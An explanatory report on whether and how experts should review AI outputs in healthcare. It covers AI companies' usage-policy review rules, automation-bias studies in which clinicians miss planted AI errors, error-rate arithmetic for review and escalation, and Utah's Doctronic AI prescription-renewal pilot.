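OpenAI was right that the restriction wasn't new. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* cites archived pages from March 2025 with the same restriction, and a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025 already has the new phrase. The two phrases do differ, though, because "licensed" is stricter than "qualified", but "involvement" is much looser than "review". A doctor who helped design an app but never saw any of its answers has arguably been involved.

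The false reports treated a rule for customers as a rule about the model. ChatGPT kept giving health answers that no doctor had reviewed, because OpenAI's policy doesn't require OpenAI to review them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for AI companies to shift liability to their users. The 2026 wording refers to tools for others, which makes the same misunderstanding less likely. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that this revision sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses, while OpenAI describes them in its changelog as clarified.

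### The painkiller draft under both policies

If the hospital built the pharmacist's research assistant on a model from one of the two companies, the review requirements would apply to the draft's four passages as follows.

| Passage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary of the published trials | No review: general information and internal research | No review: not tailored to anyone, and no action follows automatically |
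| 2. New pooled estimate of bleeding risk | No review: internal analysis that concerns no individual | No review, for the same reasons |
| 3. Daily dose for a named patient | Review by a qualified person before anyone delivers or acts on it: a dose is a medical trigger | A licensed professional must be involved, because the advice is tailored; a human must review any automatic order |
| 4. "The storage process is safe" | No review: business operations, with no advice to an individual | Probably no review, unless the advice requires a licence or software acts on it |

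The review requirement applies to passage three when the dose is about to leave the pharmacy. While the dose is still a draft on the pharmacist's screen, it is internal work, and the assistant breaks no rule by writing it. The pharmacist can be the reviewer, so in this hospital both policies require little more than what a pharmacist should already do. If the assistant sent the dose straight to the ward's ordering system and a nurse gave it, the hospital would breach both policies.

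The policies differ most on passage four. Anthropic's 11 areas don't include engineering, and its separate rules for physical equipment apply only when a model's output controls the equipment. OpenAI's ban covers any advice that requires a licence. The October 2025 version gave legal and medical advice as examples, but the current one gives none, and engineers hold licences too. If the law where the supplier operates reserves this kind of safety assessment for a licensed engineer, a tool that provides it needs an engineer's involvement under OpenAI's policy. Otherwise, neither policy requires review of the passage, even though an error in it could injure everyone in a warehouse.

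### Two disputable cases

Suppose, as an invented example, that the hospital's rule for the painkiller is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, halved for patients with poor kidney function. If a nurse enters 70 kg and ticks the box for poor kidney function, the assistant multiplies and halves to get 350 mg. As worded, Anthropic's policy does not require review of this answer, because it excludes the application of a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgement about the individual.

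Suppose an AI assistant calculates a drug dose using figures from the patient's record. It finds a weight of 70 kg from last year, a weight of 58 kg from this week and a borderline kidney test. The dose could be anywhere from 290 to 700 mg, depending on which weight the assistant uses and how it reads the test. Choosing among these requires a judgement about the individual patient, even though the formula is the same and the output is still a single number. A fixed rule, such as always using the latest weight, could settle which weight to use, but not how to read the kidney test. Nobody can tell from the number alone how the assistant arrived at it, so the safe policy for a hospital is to review every dose.

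In the other case, which is real, the developer who quoted OpenAI's older rule in *API usage policy* had built an app in which the model acts as an expert longevity doctor. The app was becoming popular, and the developer wanted to know whether a professional had to review the chat messages. In its favour, the app stored no personal data and drew on medical sources, and much discussion of longevity is about sleep and exercise.

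An app that stores no data may still need expert review, because a user can type in blood results and get a tailored answer in one conversation. Under Anthropic's current policy, the classification would change from message to message. An explanation of how a diabetes drug works is general information, while the reply to "my blood sugar is 110, should I take it?" is a medical recommendation. The developer would need software that recognises such recommendations and holds them for a professional. OpenAI's current rule applies to the tool as a whole. If the app gives tailored advice that requires a licence, a licensed professional must be appropriately involved, which might mean reading each message or only approving the design. An app that describes its AI to users as a doctor breaks the rule on credentials, whatever advice it gives.

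Under a California law in force since January 2025, an AI-generated message to a patient that contains clinical information must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human provider, unless a licensed professional has read and approved it, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Because the rule applies to any clinical information, nobody has to decide whether a message is information or advice. The rule also covers harmless messages, which may be why the law accepts a disclaimer in place of review.

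### General scientific conclusions

None of the three companies' general policies requires an expert to check the pooled estimate in passage two, even if the hospital publishes it. The closest they come is a ban on falsehood. Anthropic forbids users to create or disseminate false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. The clause doesn't mention intent, although it appears under the heading of disinformation, which usually means deliberate deception. Google forbids misleading claims about harmful health practices only when the purpose is to deceive. OpenAI has a general ban on deceit and nothing specific to medicine or science. A hospital that published a wrong estimate in good faith might therefore break Anthropic's rule, but probably neither of the others. A ban on false claims also doesn't require anyone to check for errors before publication.

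Anthropic's 2024 policy listed automatic publishing of AI-generated content as a high-risk use, but it required review only of advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. The November 2026 list omits the category, and Search Engine Journal found no explanation for its removal in the company's announcement.

The better defence of this gap is practical. A rule that covered every scientific conclusion would also cover school essays and casual questions about dinosaurs, and an AI company is badly placed to decide who is competent to judge a meta-analysis. A weaker defence is that a general conclusion can hurt a patient only if somebody applies it, and the policies require review at that point. That review can miss an error in the conclusion itself. A pharmacist who reviews a dose will normally check it against published figures, so if a published figure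 is wrong, many careful pharmacists can approve the wrong dose.

So the duty to check general conclusions comes from publishers and research organisations. If the pharmacist's hospital has no rule requiring a check and doesn't submit the estimate to a journal, it can change its prescribing based on the 19% figure without anyone having checked the calculation.

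## How many errors expert reviewers catch

A review requirement makes patients safer only if the qualified reviewer notices what is wrong. In studies where researchers gave experts AI outputs with known errors, the experts caught from about 20% to nearly 90% of the errors. Experts tend to catch more errors when they can quickly check the output against something else than when they have to make the whole judgement again.

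Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known medical experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment in detail.

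When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than with any system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment also compared correct advice only with wrong advice, so the radiologists might have misgraded some of the mammograms even without any advice.

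In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the AI's only error in these cases was failing to mark the cancer, and the readers searched less effectively as a result. The equivalent in a research report would be a relevant trial that the assistant left out.

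Experience seems to help more in some tasks than in others. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimates were misleading, the share of cases in which junior residents chose the right next step fell from 77% to 45%. For senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, it fell only from 91% to 89%. Similarly, in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers of brain scans but not very experienced ones.

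Chance may partly explain why experience protected these readers so much better than the mammogram readers, since both newer studies were very small. The misleading risk estimates also differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points and appeared beside a written description of the lesion that contradicted them, whereas a BI-RADS grade can be a much closer call. An expert who is unsure has more reason to defer, whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

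### Physicians and language models

A mammogram grade is a single number. Language models write paragraphs, with reasons, and two newer experiments tested whether doctors catch errors in those.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

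Independent doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given only sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The lower average includes three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

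The physicians were still susceptible to wrong AI advice after the course. Because the trial had no untrained group, it's unclear whether the course helped. The trial also had no group working without AI. A larger simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did measure a baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

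Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to reviewing AI output before release than that of the physicians in Pakistan, who used AI as an adviser. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts had serious problems, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

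In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts that included four errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, only five noticed the diabetic emergency, and only one corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed message without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the message but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would count those messages as successes. Agreement with the draft is no better a measure, because it includes cases where doctors approve a wrong draft.

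The researchers suspected that the good drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. If so, doctors could miss a larger share of errors in a real clinic, where bad drafts are presumably rarer than four in 18. But doctors may also read more carefully when the patient is a real child, and a simulation can't show which effect is larger.

### Pharmacists and pills

Pharmacists did much better in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty pharmacists looked at photographs of filled pill bottles and decided whether the contents matched a reference picture of the prescribed drug. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Half saw only the AI's assessment of features such as colour and imprint, and the other half also saw a chart of its confidence.

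The most dangerous AI error was approving a bottle that contained the wrong drug. Pharmacists who saw only the AI's verdict caught this error 76.7% of the time (23 of 30), and those who also saw the confidence chart caught it 83.3% of the time (25 of 30). Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference between the displays could easily be due to chance. Without AI, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of wrong drugs, so the bad advice did little harm, if any.

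The likely reason is that the evidence was on the same screen as the advice, and comparing two pictures takes about a second. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI didn't reduce how often pharmacists looked at the filled bottle. They looked at it for a median of 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right, which suggests that they noticed something odd. The doctors in the case of the diabetic child could compare the draft only with the patient's message and their own knowledge.

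### Residual error

Reviewers also change right answers into wrong ones. A pharmacist might "correct" a sound dose after misreading a kidney test. The residual error, meaning the share of outputs still wrong after review, therefore depends on the AI's error rate e and the detection rate d, as before, and also on f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil:

residual error = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

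The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce.

In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 doses (5%) were wrong, and reviewers caught and fixed 60% of those errors, leaving 20. If the reviewers also introduce errors into 1% of the 950 correct doses, they add about 9.5 errors, and review lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.95%.

If a better model is wrong 0.5% of the time, 1,000 doses include five wrong ones. The same reviewers fix three of these and miss two, but they also make about ten of the 995 correct doses wrong. Review therefore raises the error rate from 0.5% to about 1.2%, and the hospital also pays for the reviewers' time.

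Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewers fix more than they add:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

With d at 60% and f at 1%, this holds as long as the AI is wrong more than about 1.6% of the time. Some current systems may be near that threshold, depending on what counts as an error. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites an evaluation of 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which two contained hallucinations and 25 omitted something. At these values of d and f, review would barely be worthwhile if only hallucinations count as errors, but well worthwhile if omissions count too. However, omissions may be harder to catch, as they were for the mammogram readers, in which case d would be lower than 60%.

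In the pharmacist trial, the AI's recommendation was wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles. Pharmacists who saw only its verdict corrected 81% of the wrong recommendations (d) and overruled about 2.8% of the right ones (f), which cut the error rate from 18% to 5.8%. But Lester and colleagues had deliberately included bottles that the AI got wrong. Its natural error rate is about 1.5%, and at that rate the same d and f would give a residual error of 3%, double the rate without review.

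This doesn't mean pharmacies should stop checking. Pharmacists who had found a tool right 98 times out of 100 would presumably overrule it less often than these did, so f would fall, and d might too. For review to break even at the original d, they would have to turn fewer than about 1.3% of correct recommendations into wrong ones.

The formula also counts every error equally, even though approving the wrong drug can put someone in hospital, while rejecting the right one leads to a second look. The table below shows these two errors separately, using the rates Lester and colleagues report for each kind of advice.

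| Errors per 100 bottles | Wrong drug approved | Right drug rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation alone | 2.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Pharmacist alone | 4.5 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Pharmacist with AI verdict | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Pharmacist with AI verdict and confidence | 1.2 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Pharmacists made fewer total errors when they saw only the verdict. Those who also saw the confidence chart approved about half as many wrong drugs but rejected more correct ones, and most patients would accept that trade.

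A hospital can account for severity by multiplying each side of the condition by the harm that kind of error does. In the 0.5% example, reviewers fix three errors and add ten. If the errors they fix are each ten times as harmful as the ones they add, review is still clearly worth having. Harm can vary this widely in practice. *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, from Mass General Brigham, reports a test of patient messages drafted by OpenAI's older GPT-4. If nobody had edited them, 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk, and 0.6% could have led to death. A reviewer who caught only the potentially fatal drafts would detect about 8% of the risky ones and would still be well worth employing.

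### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can catch more errors if they commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, because the AI's answer then can't anchor their judgement.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with conflicting results on when reviewers should see the AI's advice. In one, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own first judgement. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. When they had to judge first, they rarely changed their minds afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. Judging first may therefore make reviewers less deferential to the AI but too reluctant to revise their own judgements.

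Kim and colleagues' own experiment measured trust, not accuracy. In one version, the AI's output appeared only when it conflicted with a pharmacist's decision. When it contradicted a correct decision, trust in the AI fell about two points more on a 100-point scale than when the same kind of error had been on the screen from the start. The difference is small, but people may eventually stop paying attention to a tool that interrupts them needlessly.

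The larger difficulty is the time and effort that judging first takes, so it suits short outputs with a definite answer. The hospital pharmacist can work out one patient's painkiller dose in a few minutes and then compare it with the assistant's. A statistician who wanted an independent figure for the bleeding risk would have to find the trials, extract the results and pool them. The assistant's answer would then be of little use except as a second opinion.

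### Planting known errors

A hospital can't tell from ordinary work how many errors its reviewers miss, because nobody has a list of all the errors. If it plants some errors itself, it can count how many of those the reviewers miss.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a careful way to test evaluators. The tester starts with a case with a verified correct answer, then makes a copy that changes exactly one fact. If the wording or length changed too, nobody could tell what the evaluator reacted to. The verified original is as important as the altered copy, because without it an evaluator who objects to everything would get full marks.

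Lavinda, a chemist, tested ChatGPT, not human reviewers, on a student experiment that makes adipic acid. Each of the five altered versions had one intended error, but three also had another change, which Lavinda says a proper study should avoid. ChatGPT identified three of the five errors when asked for a routine evaluation, and the other two after a message claiming that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. It also raised some speculative doubts about the correct version but kept the right calculation.

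One version of a chemistry problem listed 2.75 litres of an ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT accepted this, rearranged the calculation around it and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. When challenged, it identified the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%, though the correct figure was about 55.5%. Detecting an error and repairing it are separate skills, so a test of reviewers should score both. The test ran each version of this single problem only once, so it is very weak evidence of how often models fail, but it shows that the method can distinguish the two skills.

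The method would measure both d and f if it were applied to people. The hospital could slip verified painkiller drafts and copies with one altered dose into the pharmacists' normal queue, giving the two versions of the same case to different pharmacists. Its software would have to withdraw each altered draft as soon as the pharmacist had decided, so that the wrong dose couldn't reach a patient.

Good estimates need many cases. If a pharmacist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Measuring f, the share of correct drafts a reviewer spoils, is even harder, because a reviewer who spoils 1% of them will spoil only about ten in 1,000. Most hospitals would have to pool results across a department, so they could judge whether their review process works but not which pharmacist needs help.

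### Warnings

Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes takes little effort and helps a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of dark and light cells, with advice from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first of three experiments, with 175 university students, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but the first made people less likely to follow bad advice. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped.

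The third experiment added a group that worked without AI, and this group made fewer errors than the participants who had the AI and the warning. The task was easy to do well without help, so the warned participants made mistakes they could have avoided by ignoring the AI. These participants weren't experts and had nothing at stake, and pharmacists might take a warning more seriously. But the physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of training, which is much more thorough than a warning, and the planted errors still misled them.

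A general warning doesn't show reviewers where to look for errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a more specific warning. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The average judgement of three other language models determined the traffic light's colour.

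The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the most promising result among the remedies because the traffic light directs reviewers' limited attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. A green light on a wrong answer could also make a reviewer more likely to accept it, and the models behind the light may make the same mistakes as the model they are checking.

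### Explanations

An AI's explanations often fail to help reviewers catch more errors, and some studies have found that they make people rely on the AI even more. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Sánchez notes that many explanations of AI answers are approximations that software computes after the AI has produced its answer, and they may not reflect how the AI reached it. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. Such an explanation can persuade a reviewer without helping them tell a right answer from a wrong one.

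Language models can also show their reasoning as text. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested this with physicians who first saw a model's diagnosis and then its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The study's statistical uncertainty is very large, so its results indicate at most the direction of the effect.

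If the assistant provides the two trial results, their standard errors and its choice of method, a statistician can recompute the painkiller's 19% increase in bleeding risk in minutes and ask why the assistant assumed a single underlying effect. A paragraph on why the assistant is confident in that figure gives the statistician nothing to check. Sánchez likewise favours identified sources and stated uncertainty over written justification.

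### Whether to drop review or redesign it

Some people conclude from this evidence that expert review is a formality. They argue that if doctors miss two thirds of the errors in short messages, a signature on a long research report mainly gives readers false confidence and gives the hospital somebody to blame. They also expect that as models improve, reviewers will eventually make more mistakes than they fix.

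A trial of GPT-4, which Sánchez considers the most rigorous test of open-ended diagnosis, supports this side. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to the model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access did little to improve the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

There is also a precedent for omitting expert review. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system screened for eye damage without a specialist checking its readings at the point of care. It detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of patients without eye damage, which met the targets agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration.

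But that system was allowed to work unsupervised because it had passed a test on the exact task it would perform. Hospitals often lack such a test. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Nobody should have trusted the model unsupervised, but the doctors who saw its alerts one patient at a time hadn't recognised how inaccurate it was.

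The GPT-4 trial is also weaker evidence against review than it looks. The physicians had access to a chatbot while solving cases, rather than reviewing drafts, and some may not have known how to question it. The researchers had also written the cases out in full, which made the task easier for the model than it would be in a clinic.

Advocates of redesigning review can cite much larger trials in which people did better with AI than without it. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial, AI that marked suspicious spots during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40% to 55%. Sánchez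 suggests that these systems help because they point to something the doctor can check by looking, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested that explanation directly, though it is also consistent with the pharmacists' results.

Even a well-designed review may become less effective over time. After four Polish centres introduced AI into colonoscopy, the rate at which experienced doctors found growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods, and the patients in each may have differed. If the doctors' skills did decline, reviewers who rely on AI every day would slowly get worse at noticing its errors, and a hospital would have to keep testing them.

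Those who favor redesigning the output have the better argument when someone can make it easy to check. For the painkiller draft, that means showing the pharmacist the patient's weight and kidney results next to the dose, and giving the statistician the trial data along with the pooled figure. When reviewers have only the finished text, the closest evidence comes from the 20 doctors who reviewed four flawed messages. A hospital that relies on this kind of review should expect to miss most errors.

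## How much output must be reviewed

A hospital whose pharmacists catch 60% of wrong doses must still decide how many doses they check. They can check every dose before patients receive it, every dose afterwards, or only a sample. Some US states forbid AI systems to do this kind of work. Utah instead signs contracts with companies whose software renews or writes prescriptions, and the contracts require less review as the software builds a track record.

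### Three designs

Only reviewing every output before release can stop every kind of wrong output from reaching a patient. Reviewing every output after release avoids the delay but takes as much of the reviewers' time. Reviewing a sample saves most of that time but leaves most outputs unreviewed.

The table applies these designs to the hypothetical hospital described earlier, where 50 of 1,000 doses are wrong and pharmacists catch 60% of the errors in the doses they review. After a day's delay, they can help only a third of the patients affected by the errors they find.

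| Design | Doses reviewed | Wrong doses found | Patients spared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything first | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Everything afterwards | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 10% sample afterwards | 100 | 3 | 1 |

The hospital learns as much about the AI's error rate from reviewing everything afterwards as from reviewing it beforehand, but later review protects fewer patients. The sample protects only one patient out of 50, so its main use is to check whether the error rate has gone up. It is therefore suitable only when the hospital already has good reason to think the rate is low.

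The same choice arises within a single long report. Suppose the painkiller report makes 40 factual claims, five of them wrong, and a statistician checks four randomly chosen claims against their sources. The chance that at least one of the four is wrong is about 43%. If the statistician finds an error, they should check the other 36 claims. If they find none, the report could easily still contain five errors.

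### Escalation and deferral

Escalation means the AI system passes cases that fall outside set limits to a human expert. Any of these designs can include it, and it matters most when nobody reviews all the output.

The simplest limits are fixed rules, often called hard stops. Legion Health, one of the companies with a Utah contract, uses AI to renew psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company's software must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person.

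Fixed rules cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. A deferral algorithm uses past cases to work out where a human does better than the AI. A simple one has five steps:

1. Collect past cases with a verified right answer, along with the AI's answer, its confidence score and a physician's answer.
2. Sort the cases into bands by the AI's confidence.
3. In each band, measure the AI's error rate, a, and the physician's, p.
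4. Send future cases in that band to a physician if (a − p) × H > c, where H is the harm from an error and c is the cost of a review, including the delay.
5. Test the rule on new cases, and keep sending physicians a few of the high-confidence ones so that the error rates stay up to date.

The next table shows how this might work for 1,000 requests to renew a prescription, with invented figures.

| AI's confidence | Requests | AI's error rate | Physician's error rate | Reviews needed to avoid one error |
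|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 0.5% | 2% | Review adds errors |
| Medium | 200 | 4% | 3% | 100 |
| Low | 100 | 20% | 6% | 7 |

The AI alone would make about 32 errors and the physician alone 26. If the physician reviews the medium and low bands and the AI handles the rest, together they make about 16. Sending the low band to the physician is clearly worthwhile. Sending the medium band adds 200 reviews and avoids two errors, which is worthwhile for a blood thinner but probably not for a hay fever tablet.

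Using the AI's confidence to decide which cases a physician reviews works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Software that has no record that a patient's kidneys are failing can be very confident and wrong, and the algorithm will then not send the case to the physician. A sensible system therefore also has a fixed rule that escalates any case missing important information.

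### Doctronic's agreement

Doctronic runs an AI health chatbot. Its contract with Utah, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, was signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules against the company for 12 months. The contract lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, but not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

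A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It must escalate when the information conflicts, when the patient may have a complication from the drug, or when the case exceeds preset complexity thresholds, which the agreement doesn't specify. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

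The agreement reduces review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. One benchmark is concordance, the share of cases in which the physician agrees with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum for Doctronic.

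Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, gave a different number for the first phase, saying that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the difference. The office amended the agreement so that each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Before the change, 250 in total were enough. The office must also approve each move.

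The amendment makes a large difference to what a clean record can show. If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the highest error rate that remains plausible is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If experts review a random sample of n cases and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the system's error rate is roughly 3 divided by n, or 1.2% for 250 cases. A system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no errors in the sample.

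Doctronic's list of roughly 190 drugs ranges from vitamin D to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, the first 250 prescriptions would include about ten of them. Ten cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. Under the original rule, the software could therefore have begun renewing blood thinners without prior review while getting as many as one in four wrong. If 250 blood thinner renewals were reviewed without an error, the upper limit would fall to 1.2%, or 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000.

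Both limits assume reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in a sample of 250 is consistent with a true error rate of about 2%.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The pilot went live in January 2026. Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, said it learned of the agreement only afterwards. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The consumer group Public Citizen agreed in its May *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), objecting to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork because laboratory tests may be overdue or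 the patient's condition may have changed.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, that the state could cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board should have raised its concerns in a public meeting.

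This answered the demand for immediate suspension well but did little to address the board's main worry, that software would authorise refills without clinical oversight, which would happen only in the later phases. The pilot was safe in April because physicians were still making the final decision, so its safety then doesn't show what will happen when they stop.

Two weeks later, the state made a better case in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics had complained that Doctronic's software has access to a record of filled prescriptions but not the patient's full health record, so it can miss recent blood tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. The office replied that many ordinary renewals are made with no more information than this. Covering doctors work through queues of refill requests without looking closely at each patient's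 recent results, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, may dispense an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office also cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Requiring a full record would turn many of them away or make them accept a telehealth appointment first. The office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free telehealth visit, and ask those who decline why.

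The comparison with ordinary care is fair but limited. The memorandum concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. The memorandum also relies on the claim that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself says kidney tests are relevant.

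The board's pressure changed the pilot. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, came off Doctronic's list. The office proposed that the software ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned surgery before each refill, and send the case to a physician if they answer "yes" to any question. It also proposed a required physician visit at about 90 days, with current lab results on file. These escalation rules cover one class of drug and seem better suited to the danger than any general threshold for complexity.

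The memorandum also covered Doctronic's liability. The company's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. The office now says its agreements prohibit broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm.

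Every renewal still carries a physician's name, which the office presents as proof that somebody is accountable. But under the signed agreement, the licensing division won't discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber, although an injured patient can still sue. Once review drops to a sample, most renewals will name a physician who never saw them and whose licence isn't at risk.

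### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

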